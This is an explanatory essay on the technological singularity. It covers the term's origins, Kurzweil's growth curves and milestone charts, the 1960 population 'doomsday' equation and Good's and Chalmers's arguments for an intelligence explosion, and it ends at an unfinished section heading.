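# The technological singularity: the evidence for it and for what it is said to bring

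## What the singularity is and what its proponents promise

The technological singularity is a predicted break in human history caused by runaway technological growth. Most people who predict it expect it to come once machines more intelligent than people begin to design even more intelligent machines. Proponents say it will bring cures for disease, an end to ageing, minds that run on computers and goods that cost almost nothing. Several also think it could wipe out the human species. The best-known date for it is 2045, though in 2026 some technology executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, declared that it had already begun.

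### Where the word comes from

The earliest known use of "singularity" for a turn in human affairs is second-hand. In *John von Neumann*, Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann, who had died in February 1957. They had discussed ever faster technological progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. Ulam described the conversation in one sentence, without giving its date or mentioning intelligent machines. He used no quotation marks, though later writers often print the sentence as von Neumann's own words.

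The idea of a singularity is older than the word. In *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 collection of essays by believers and sceptics, Eden, Moor and colleagues trace it to the American writer Henry Adams. In 1904 Adams proposed measuring technological progress by the amount of coal a society burns. Five years later he drew history as a curve climbing towards a vertical line, and he expected the curve to reach that line by about 2025.

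The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced intelligent machines into the idea of the singularity. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) begins with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, defined as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine before the end of the twentieth century.

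Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, combined Good's idea of the machine with von Neumann's term "singularity". By his own account, he first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. The SF Dictionary's *Singularity* entry gives his column in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni* as its earliest printed example. In the column, he described a coming transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He complained, partly as a novelist, that an intelligible story set more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back.

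Ten years later, at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years, and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He named four ways it might happen: computers might become superhuman on their own, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might merge closely with their machines, or biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, whereas von Neumann seemed to him to have had ordinary progress in mind. Without superhuman intelligence, Vinge wrote, people would get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed.

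Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, popularized the idea with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He based his argument on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that technological change speeds up exponentially because each advance helps to produce the next. He predicted that the singularity would come in 2045 and, as Eden and colleagues quote him, expected a "rupture in the fabric of human history". He expects people to merge with the machines, whereas Vinge announced the end of the human era. In his sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept the 2045 date, as well as his date of 2029 for machines of human-level intelligence.

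### Three versions and where they conflict

By 2007 the word "singularity" covered so many ideas that Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted its users into three schools. He gave each school a fairly modest "core claim" and a more ambitious "strong claim".

Kurzweil's school of accelerating change starts from the observation that technological advances speed up further advances. It concludes that people who expect the coming decades to bring roughly as much change as past decades will guess too low. In its strong form, the school claims that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when a given invention, including artificial intelligence, will arrive.

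Vinge's school takes its name from the event horizon, the boundary around a black hole that no light from inside can cross. The school holds that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that once something smarter takes over, the future will differ in kind from anything people have known. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all, just as nobody can know where Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, will move next without playing as well as Deep Blue.

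The third school, in which Yudkowsky placed Good and himself, is the intelligence explosion. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version of the claim, the loop behaves like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement leading, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. This happens at the speed of transistors instead of neurons and continues until it reaches physical limits. The result is superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly all intellectual work.

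Although the core claims support each other, the strong claims conflict, as an example from Yudkowsky shows. It extends Moore's law, the observation that the capacity of computer hardware doubles about every two years, to 2099. If smarter-than-human machines arrive before then, a strict follower of Vinge would consider the rest of the curve unpredictable. A believer in the intelligence explosion would also object, because progress should far outpace the old curve once the designers think at transistor speed.

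A promise about life after the singularity is a prediction, so a person who holds the strong event-horizon claim cannot consistently promise benefits or warn of extinction. A softer reading allows some predictions, just as a weak chess player who cannot foresee Deep Blue's moves can still foresee that it will win. Vinge seems to have held something like this view, since he discussed outcomes, including human extinction, and reasoned about them from the way people treat animals. But predicting the winner works in chess because Deep Blue's goal is known. For a superintelligence, the softer reading supports the claim that it could cure cancer, but the claim that it will do so requires some knowledge of its aims.

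According to AISafety.info, a site that introduces newcomers to the risks of AI, the word "singularity" is used inconsistently, and people who work on AI alignment have largely stopped using it.

### What a testable version has to state

Eden and colleagues found that their contributors disagreed about the causes, consequences and timescale of a singularity, and even about whether it was an event or a period. They wanted a coherent conjecture that evidence could refute. They concluded that all the accounts shared acceleration in some quantity and a discontinuity in history. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, sets this out as three components. A singularity hypothesis names a quantity, claims that its growth will accelerate, and claims that this acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, had already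 added superintelligence as a requirement.

Authors have proposed several quantities for measuring the growth that leads to a singularity, including computations per second per dollar, the growth rate of the economy, total output of goods and services, and the rate at which energy flows through a system relative to its mass. The choice matters because a steep rise in one does not imply a steep rise in another. For example, computing can get steadily cheaper for decades while the economy grows at its usual pace. Thorstad, a philosopher who thinks the hypothesis false, takes the quantity to be the general intelligence of AI systems. Advocates care most about this quantity, but it has no agreed unit. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that the concept makes sense, but asks for clarification when somebody claims that machine intelligence has grown thirty-three-million-fold in fifty years.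 That figure equals twenty-five doublings, one every two years, so it looks very much like Moore's law relabelled as growth in intelligence.

Advocates generally have in mind a discontinuity in which machines surpass the human level by several orders of magnitude. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel specify a hundred to a thousand times that level. The philosopher David Chalmers, in a passage that Thorstad quotes, specifies a machine as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts the acceleration but rejects the discontinuity. He regards superintelligence as a plausible next step in cosmic evolution and sees no reason to rank it above earlier steps.

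### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

"Accelerating" growth can mean that the amount added in each period rises or that the percentage growth rate rises. Exponential growth accelerates only in the first sense, because its percentage rate stays constant. A quantity that goes from 1 to 2 and then from 2 to 4 adds more the second time but grows by 100% both times. In the formulas below, x(t) is the quantity after t years and x₀ is its starting value.

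Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, T:

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/T)

A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every 8 years reaches 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 at years 8, 16, 24, 32 and 40.

In hyperbolic growth the doubling time keeps shrinking. The simplest case, with B as the critical date, is:

x(t) = x₀ / (1 − t/B)

If B is 16 years, the quantity again starts at 1 and reaches 2 at year 8, 4 at year 12, 8 at year 14, 16 at year 15 and 32 at year 15.5. At year 16 the formula divides by zero and the value becomes infinite. This is a finite-time blow-up, a property of the equation. No real stock of machines or money becomes infinite, so the equation must stop describing the world before then, and the date alone is not enough to predict what happens instead.

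Logistic growth heads for a ceiling, K:

x(t) = K / (1 + (K/x₀ − 1) · 2^(−t/T))

With a ceiling of 33 and T again at 8 years, the values at years 0, 8, 16, 24, 32 and 40 are 1, 1.9, 3.7, 6.6, 11 and 16.5. At year 64 the quantity is 29.3 and has almost stopped growing.

At year 8, the logistic and exponential examples differ by about 3%, which is less than the error in most historical data. By year 40, the exponential is nearly twice as high. The early part of a curve is therefore not enough to tell which of the two it is. World population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, which looked exponential or faster, but a 2019 United Nations projection that Thorstad cites has it flattening at around 11 billion by 2100.

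The choice between exponential and hyperbolic growth matters just as much to the prediction. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take twenty. That is fast, but it leaves time to react, and most models of an intelligence explosion assume steeper growth. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. (His curve differs slightly from the simple formula above, which would put the first doubling at nine months.) The prediction also requires growth to continue through many orders of magnitude, which a few years of rapid progress fall well short of establishing.

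### The promises

Eden separates two scenarios that are both called the singularity. In one, artificial superintelligence emerges, and the literature about it is often pessimistic. In the other, people use technology to raise their own intelligence and become "posthuman", and authors associate this scenario with the end of disease, ageing and hunger. Kurzweil makes most of the promises that come with dates. Chalmers discusses whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. David Pearce, a co-author of the 2012 overview, looks forward to the redesign of human biology.

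| Promised outcome | Who promised it | For when |
|---|---|---|
| Machines far more intelligent than any person | Good; Vinge | Before 2000 (Good); between 2005 and 2030 (Vinge) |
| Advances once thought a million years off | Vinge | The 21st century |
| An end to disease and ageing | Kurzweil | Around mid-century |
| Human minds copied into computers | Kurzweil; Chalmers | The technology by 2040 (Kurzweil); no date (Chalmers) |
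| Tiny robots that scan the brain from inside, fight infections and replace organs | Kurzweil | The 2020s for brain scans; no firm date for the rest |
| An end to hunger and most other misery | Posthuman scenario, as Eden describes it | Around mid-century |
| An end to suffering in all living things | Pearce, in the summary by Eden and colleagues | No date |

Critics sometimes call these outcomes miracles, and they mock the idea as "the rapture of the nerds", a joke about the Christian belief that the faithful will rise to heaven at the end of the world. Advocates present the outcomes as engineering. Yudkowsky complained in 2007 that some readers took away no thesis, only the impression of a "geek religion". Kurzweil has made the comparison with religion harder to rebut by defining God as the point towards which evolution is heading. Still, "miracle" prejudges the matter, since it implies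 a breach of natural law, and a cure for ageing would not obviously need one.

### What would count as evidence

Much of the popular case rests on historical trends. Eden and colleagues set it out as an Argument from Acceleration: technological progress has long been accelerating; there are good reasons to expect this to continue for several more decades; if it does, it will transform bodies, minds and societies; so the transformation is likely. Historical evidence can support the first premise, but it can support the second only by extrapolation. The forecaster Theodore Modis disputes the second premise, arguing that technological progress always levels off eventually.

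An extrapolation is more credible when there is a causal explanation for why the trend should continue. The leading candidate is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. Such a mechanism can be sound in principle but too weak in practice. Evidence of its strength includes how much AI research AI systems now do and whether this has sped up progress. Earlier forecasts are evidence of how reliable the forecasters' methods are. If a method of extrapolation was wrong about when the machines it predicted for 2010 or 2020 would arrive, its date of 2045 for the singularity deserves less trust, though the singularity may still happen.

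All of this bears much more on whether a singularity will happen than on whether it will end ageing. Thorstad reports that advocates expect machines able to upload every living person if all goes well, and able to make humanity extinct if all goes badly. Both outcomes follow from the same growth in intelligence, so evidence that such growth is likely makes both more likely, without showing which to expect.

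Each promise also depends on steps specific to it. A superintelligence that designs drugs may still have to wait years to learn whether a treatment lengthens human lives, and a flawless emulation of a brain might not be conscious. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader puts the chance of a singularity at 50%, and the chance that a singularity would end ageing at 40%. That reader should put the chance of ageing ending by this route at 20%, and new evidence that a singularity is coming would raise the 50% but not the 40%. Ordinary laboratory research might also produce a treatment for ageing without an intelligence explosion.

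## Historical curves projected into the future

Most people who predict a date for the singularity extend a historical curve. Ray Kurzweil's curves are the best known. One tracks the price of computing, and another tracks milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. An older curve tracks world population. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois fitted it with an equation that becomes infinite on 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, so the prediction can be checked against the outcome.

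### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution, with each stage supplying the methods for the next. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he gave the example that engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but now use workstations that work out many details of the next generation's design.

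Investment creates a second feedback loop. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people invest more in it, which raises the growth rate itself. Kurzweil calls the result "double exponential" growth.

He also responds to the objection that no method improves forever. He calls a method such as shrinking transistors a paradigm, and he accepts that each paradigm follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then reaching a plateau. When one paradigm nears its plateau, engineers switch to another, and in his view the successive S-curves add up to continued exponential growth.

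The essay expresses the two feedbacks as equations. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the stock of knowledge about building computers. Power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to power:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is exponential growth. If spending on computers, N, also grows exponentially, the second equation becomes dW/dt = c₂NV, and its solution is a double exponential. (The solution printed in the essay is a slip. Its exponent contains t², which makes it faster than an exponential but slower than a double exponential.)

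The predicted acceleration depends heavily on the first equation, which assumes that every addition to knowledge adds the same amount of computing power. Kurzweil considers this conservative, because innovations tend to multiply each other's effects. But if computing power grew only with the square root of knowledge, because later ideas helped less than earlier ones, the same two equations would make it rise in a straight line.

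Even the double exponential stays finite at every date, so the law never reaches infinity. Kurzweil acknowledges this and says the change would look like a break in history only to people with unenhanced brains. He therefore had to choose a threshold to get a date. He settled on 2045 because he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence was when he wrote.

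### The price of computing

Kurzweil's best evidence is a plot of how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, in constant dollars, for 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. The machines span five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. By his reading, computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

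Moore's law covers only the fifth paradigm. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the period to two years. His law is a description of the industry's record, not a law of nature, and chipmakers have needed more and more researchers to keep up with it. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019, when transistors would be only a few atoms wide. He thought it obvious that three-dimensional circuits would take over, and gave carbon nanotubes as an example.

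His essay fits the twentieth-century data with this formula:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The formula implies that the doubling time for computing power per dollar was 4.1 years in 1900, 1.2 years in 2000 and just under a year in 2020. At that pace, computing power per dollar should have grown about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil put the growth since the 2005 book at about 11,200-fold. That works out to one doubling every sixteen months, slower than the yearly doubling he reported in 2001, so by his own figures growth remained exponential but did not keep accelerating.

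The record on successors is mixed too. Computing kept getting cheaper partly because engineers built chips that do many simple calculations in parallel, such as graphics processors. Nanotube circuits have not replaced silicon. The trend continued, as Kurzweil's law requires, but he was unable to say what would extend it. The five paradigms include only four transitions, all in a field picked for its spectacular progress. Airliners, by contrast, went from propellers to jets but have cruised at about 900 kilometres an hour since the 1960s, because the supersonic successor never covered its costs.

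The plot also measures the price of calculation, not intelligence. Kurzweil acknowledges that hardware with the capacity of a brain is "necessary but not sufficient", and he expected researchers to get the software largely by reverse engineering the brain.

### The milestone chart

Kurzweil claims more broadly that all technological progress is accelerating and that its rate doubles every decade. He therefore expects the twenty-first century to bring 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of 2000. Ten decades at 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 times that rate add up to 20,460 years. But progress has no natural unit, and his evidence that it is accelerating is the spacing of important events.

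Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, plots these events on a chart. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. The wait is two billion years from the origin of life to cells, and fourteen years from the personal computer to the World Wide Web. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the value by ten. The points fall close to a straight line.

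On such a chart, a line that falls tenfold for every tenfold drop in age means that each wait is a fixed fraction of the time left before the present. If the fraction is one half, events occur 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago, and so on without end. Infinitely many events fit in before the present, so this is hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity in a finite time, and it cannot be the exponential growth of the law. If the rate of change had always doubled every decade, change five hundred years ago would have been 2⁵⁰ times slower than today, and the wait for the next milestone would have been far longer than the age of the universe.

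The blow-up date is also suspicious. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in 2006 that a chart whose axis measures years before the present will always place the singularity at "now", whenever it is drawn. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026), by the physicist turned forecaster Theodore Modis, dates fourteen milestones in human history that can be used to test this objection. The table takes eight of them and divides each wait between milestones by the age of the milestone, first as seen from 2000 and then as seen from 1800. If the ratio were constant, the points would lie on a perfectly straight line.

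| Milestone | Wait for the next one (years) | Wait ÷ age, seen from 2000 | Wait ÷ age, seen from 1800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cities, agriculture | 4,620 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Wheel, writing | 2,914 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Classical thought | 1,121 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Zero and decimals | 928 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Renaissance, printing press | 287 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Industrial revolution | 103 | 0.52 | – |
| Modern physics | 46 | 0.47 | – |
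| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 46 | 0.90 | – |

On logarithmic axes, a series with ratios between 0.4 and 1 is hard to tell from a straight line. Somebody drawing the chart in 1800 would have seen much the same pattern as somebody drawing it in 2000, and would have concluded that history was about to reach its climax. The predicted date of the climax also moves later as the chart is redrawn. Modis dates the Internet to 1995 and his next milestone, artificial intelligence, to 2023. That 28-year gap does not fit a line that ended in 2000, but it fits easily when the chart is redrawn in 2026.

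Other critics object to the choice of events. The biologist PZ Myers complained that many of the early evolutionary ones were arbitrary. For example, the chart has separate points for primates, the superfamily of apes, the family that includes humans, upright walking, the genus *Homo* and *Homo sapiens*. These points follow human ancestry through ever smaller branches of the tree of life, and a list that followed the ancestry of beetles would include quite different events.

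Kurzweil replied that the line does not depend on which events he selected. He plotted fifteen lists of key events, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same trend with more scatter. This answers the charge that he chose events to suit his theory. It does less to rule out a bias that all the compilers share, and the lists are not fully independent, since two are attributed to Modis.

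In 2006 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described such a shared bias. He had noticed that the intervals between great events seemed to halve again and again, converging on about 2040. He suggested that this might be because people remember the recent past in detail and the distant past as a few major events. Anyone who lists a similar number of events for the last century, the last thousand years and the last ten thousand years will produce a straight line on Kurzweil's chart, whatever happened in history, so adding more lists by modern authors cannot remove the effect.

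Counting innovations per person gives the opposite trend. In *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), the physicist Jonathan Huebner took more than 7,000 innovations from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by world population. The rate peaked in 1873 and had since fallen to its level in 1600. Huebner projected that it would reach the level of the Dark Ages in 2024. His count depends on an editor's choices, as Kurzweil's chart does. The number of innovations per person can also fall while the total rises, and a singularity would depend on the total.

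### Modis's check on the trend

The most detailed milestone series Kurzweil uses, with 28 entries starting at the Big Bang, comes from Modis, who draws the opposite conclusion to Kurzweil's from it. Modis recalls that he kept his distance from believers in the singularity because they sounded unscientific to him, until 2005, when an academic journal on whose editorial board he served asked him to review Kurzweil's book.

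He defines the importance of a milestone as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. He then assumes that all the milestones on his list are equally important, so the complexity each one adds is inversely proportional to the time until the next. The resulting values rise steeply. He fitted two curves to them, an exponential and the bell-shaped curve that describes the growth rate of a logistic process, which peaks at the midpoint and then falls.

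In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) reports that an exponential and a bell curve fitted the past about equally well, except that the exponential overshot the latest point. After the milestone of the 1990s, the exponential implied new ones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, each comparable to the Internet or nuclear energy. The bell curve implied one in 2033 and another in 2078. Twenty years after his original study, Modis found none of the five milestones the exponential had implied. Modis (2020), which dated the earliest to 2008 rather than 2009, had already reported the first three missing.

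This is a better test than another fit to old data, because the forecasts were made before the events. Its weakness is that Modis decides which events count as milestones. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, now treats the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone on a par with the Internet. The exponential curve still does badly. It predicted a 14-year wait for a milestone that took 28 years, and four more milestones within the twelve years after that first one. The bell curve's forecast was ten years too late. Refitted to the new list, the bell curve puts the next milestone at around 2050.

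The list is still weak evidence. Modis emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates, but the scientists whose suggestions he credits had seen his list first, and each added only one or two items. Another 25 of the 128 entries came from ChatGPT, with his corrections. The bell shape also has little support. Modis himself says the milestones before the Renaissance follow a plain exponential and hardly affect the fit, so the bend depends on about five points. The data end at the thirteenth milestone and the fitted peak falls between it and the fourteenth, so the predicted decline is entirely extrapolation, as is Kurzweil's explosion.

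### Why early data hide a ceiling

Growth towards a distant ceiling looks exponential at first, which is why Modis's two curves fitted the past equally well. The likeness lasts until the ceiling is quite near. Suppose that a quantity starts at 1, doubles every year at first and has a ceiling of 1,000. If E is the exponential with the same start and the same initial doubling time, the logistic formula becomes:

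x = E / (1 + (E − 1)/1,000)

| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Logistic below exponential by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 0.7% |
| 5 | 32 | 31.0 | 3% |
| 6.6 | 100 | 91 | 9% |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 20% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 51% |
| 13 | 8,192 | 891 | 89% |

When the exponential has reached a tenth of the ceiling, the logistic is only about 9% below the exponential. The gap at that stage is 1 − 1/1.1 for any ceiling far above the starting value. Estimates of the speed and cost of old computers are rarely that exact, and the dates of milestones never are. At this point, a ceiling of 1,000, a ceiling of a million and no ceiling at all would fit the data almost equally well. Yet the exponential is only 3.3 doublings away from the ceiling, which is less than four and a half years at one doubling every sixteen months.

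Kurzweil would agree that exponential growth ends within any single computing paradigm, but he says that growth in computing as a whole will not approach its physical limits in this century. That may be true, but it is a claim about physics and what engineers will invent, and the curve provides no evidence for it.

Kurzweil also wrote in 2005 that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable and, soon after, explosive. Modis and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter have both objected that an exponential has no knee. Every stretch has the same shape, apart from scale. A graph of ten doublings looks flat until about the seventh and then rises steeply, while on a graph of twenty the bend seems to come at about the seventeenth. The apparent knee depends on where the graph ends, so it falls close to the present on any graph that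 ends there. A date can be significant for reasons other than the curve's shape, such as being the year in which $1,000 buys as much computation as a brain performs. That significance depends on an estimate of the brain's computation, which has to be justified separately.

### The population equation that ended in November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot used 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. Biologists usually expect growth to slow as a population gets denser and its members compete for food. The three researchers thought that humans might do the reverse. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming hazards, and its growth rate might rise with its size. The formula they fitted gives the population N in year t:

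N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The curve goes to infinity at 2026.87, which is Friday, 13 November 2026. Because the exponent is almost 1, each doubling takes about half the time left before that date. The curve deviated from the estimates by about 7% on average, a close fit over nearly two thousand years.

The formula gives 2.79 billion people for 1960, when the real figure was about 3.0 billion, and 26.6 billion for 2020, when the real figure was about 7.8 billion. The predicted date had a margin of five and a half years, but with the latest date in that range and the other constants unchanged, the formula's result for 2020 is still far too high, at nearly 15 billion. On the predicted date, Friday, 13 November 2026, there were about 8.3 billion people in the world.

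The date was partly a provocation. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population. In their paper, the three researchers argued that society would have to control its birth rate deliberately. They also wrote that Charlemagne could have calculated doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They measured these errors against their own date of 2026, so the shrinking errors show only that the estimate had stabilized, not that the forecasts had become more accurate.

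For decades, population seemed to be growing at least as fast as the equation predicted. Stuart Umpleby's list of the responses includes a 1975 article in *Science* called "Is Doomsday on Target?" and one from 1987 called "Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway to the date, population was still higher than the equation predicted.

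The formula requires the annual population growth rate to keep rising, to 3% by 1994 and 14% by 2020. The real rate peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and had fallen to about 1.5% by 1994. Because population had run ahead of the curve for a while, the total still looked right about twenty-five years after growth had begun to slow. Any curve that tracks an accumulated total could hide a slowdown in this way, so forecasters can get earlier warning from the growth rate.

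The data also never pointed to 2026 alone. According to the blog post *End of the world in 2026?*, population left the original curve around 2000, and a curve with an exponent of 1.17 that reaches infinity in about 2100 also fits reasonably well. A follow-up, *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model*, adds a ceiling to the equation and fits the same data without population becoming infinite.

*The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* fits a hyperbola to a series of milestones, with an equation very similar to von Foerster's for population growth. The curve goes to infinity in about 2027, which the paper interprets as a turning point after which the pace of change slows down.

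### Why population growth was hyperbolic and why that ended

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer combined two old ideas to explain why the fit had worked for so long. The first was Thomas Malthus's argument that when people can produce more food, they raise more children until income per person falls back to subsistence. The second was that an invention, unlike food, can be used by one person without leaving less for others. A population twice as large will have about twice as many inventors, and each invention benefits the whole population.

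In symbols, let A be the level of technology and N the population. With a fixed amount of land, output is A·N^α, where α is less than 1 because each additional worker adds less than the one before. Income per person is then A·N^(α−1). If population always adjusts until income equals the subsistence level s:

N = (A/s)^(1/(1−α))

If each person contributes equally to invention, technology grows at a rate of g·N, where g measures how inventive people are. The growth rate of the population follows:

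(dN/dt)/N = g·N / (1 − α)

The growth rate is proportional to the population, which makes growth hyperbolic with an exponent of exactly 1, compared with the 0.99 that von Foerster, Mora and Amiot had found.

Kremer also had evidence apart from the curve. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island off from each other. If more people produce more ideas, the largest of these regions should have advanced furthest by the time Europeans crossed the oceans. Around 1500, the regions' ranking by technology did match their ranking by size, from the Old World down to Tasmania, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. Five cases are not many, and the regions also differed in their crops, animals and climate. Still, the comparison tested the theory against data other than the world population figures that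 had suggested it.

The model also accounts for why the growth stopped. People can have children only so fast, and eventually technology advanced faster than the population could grow. Incomes then rose above subsistence. At first this meant more surviving children, but as people became richer still, they chose smaller families, a change known as the demographic transition. After that, better technology made people richer instead of more numerous, which ended the feedback in which new ideas supported more people, who produced more ideas. This did not require a shortage of food or land, and no one could have predicted the date from the population figures before 1960.

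### What a curve can show without a mechanism

A fitted curve can summarize past data compactly, and it is a reasonable guide to the near future while the causes of the trend stay the same. Once the forecasts of two curves have drifted far enough apart, new data can refute one of them, as the population of 2020 refuted the 1960 equation. Until then, the data cannot settle which of the curves that fit it is right. Long-run growth is an extreme case, since the economist Robin Hanson describes it as a few separate exponential phases and others describe it as one hyperbola.

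A mechanism makes a projected curve more credible only if somebody has checked each part of it. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot proposed a mechanism, and the part about cooperation was close to Kremer's. But they left out how wealth affects the number of children people want, and that effect is why population growth stopped following their curve. Kurzweil's law should be tested in a similar way. The falling price of computing has identifiable causes in investment and chip design, and observers can watch each of them for signs of exhaustion. The milestone chart has no unit and no separate evidence that one event led to the next, so it adds very little to the case for a singularity.

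Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that hyperbolic growth has returned as a hypothesis about software. The equation has the same form as the one for population, but the ideas come from AI systems instead of people. Programs can be copied regardless of how many children people want, so the demographic transition would not break this loop. The loop could still fail for other reasons, for example if each improvement made the next one much harder to find.

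## How self-improving AI is supposed to cause an intelligence explosion

The case for a singularity now rests mainly on recursive self-improvement rather than on extrapolating historical trends. I. J. Good set out the argument in a few sentences in the 1960s. Philosophers have since divided it into premises, and economists and computer scientists have written it as equations. The equations show under what conditions self-improvement would lead to an intelligence explosion and under what conditions it would taper off.

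### Good's argument

Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. He wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". He thought building it would require a better understanding of the human brain or of human thought, but his argument about what happens next does not depend on how people build the first machine.

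A machine could be better than people at designing machines and still be unable to design one better than itself. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, avoids this problem by supposing that people designed the first such machine. That machine is no better than the best one people could design, so if it can design something better than that, it can design something better than itself. Its successor is an even better designer, so the same reasoning applies to it.

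This reasoning leads to a series of ever better machines, but it doesn't establish how large the improvements are. If the second machine is 10% more intelligent than the first, the third is 5% more intelligent than the second, and the gains keep halving, every machine surpasses the one before, yet none is ever more than about 21% more intelligent than the first.

### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for superintelligence. His argument has three premises:

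1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He adds the proviso "absent defeaters" to each premise. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a ban on the research. He defines the term this narrowly because the conclusion would be nearly trivial if defeaters included anything that prevents superintelligence.

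To support the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that a close enough emulation would be AI. Some critics reply that no ordinary computer could do what a brain does. Others, such as John Searle, object that the emulation might have no mind. Chalmers answers that the system need not be an ordinary computer, and that for this argument he measures intelligence by behaviour alone. A superintelligence without a mind would still transform the world. In 2010 he thought human-level AI would more likely than not arrive by 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

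The second premise depends on people creating AI by a method they can keep improving, such as writing software. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents cannot keep improving the process to get steadily more intelligent children.

The explosion comes from the third premise, which relies on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence yields a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine can produce a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 73 generations. The thesis fails if intelligence has an upper limit, if the gains shrink with each generation, or if more intelligent systems are not better designers. Chalmers thought the thesis was perhaps the most promising part of his argument to attack, and Thorstad directs several of his objections at it.

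Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. Suppose researchers double the speed of computers every two years, and AI systems then take over their work. After the first doubling the AI researchers run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. In principle, machines could become faster without becoming more intelligent, or the reverse. Chalmers thinks the two processes would work particularly well together, although the laws of physics would stop both short of infinity.

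### Bostrom's ratio of effort to difficulty

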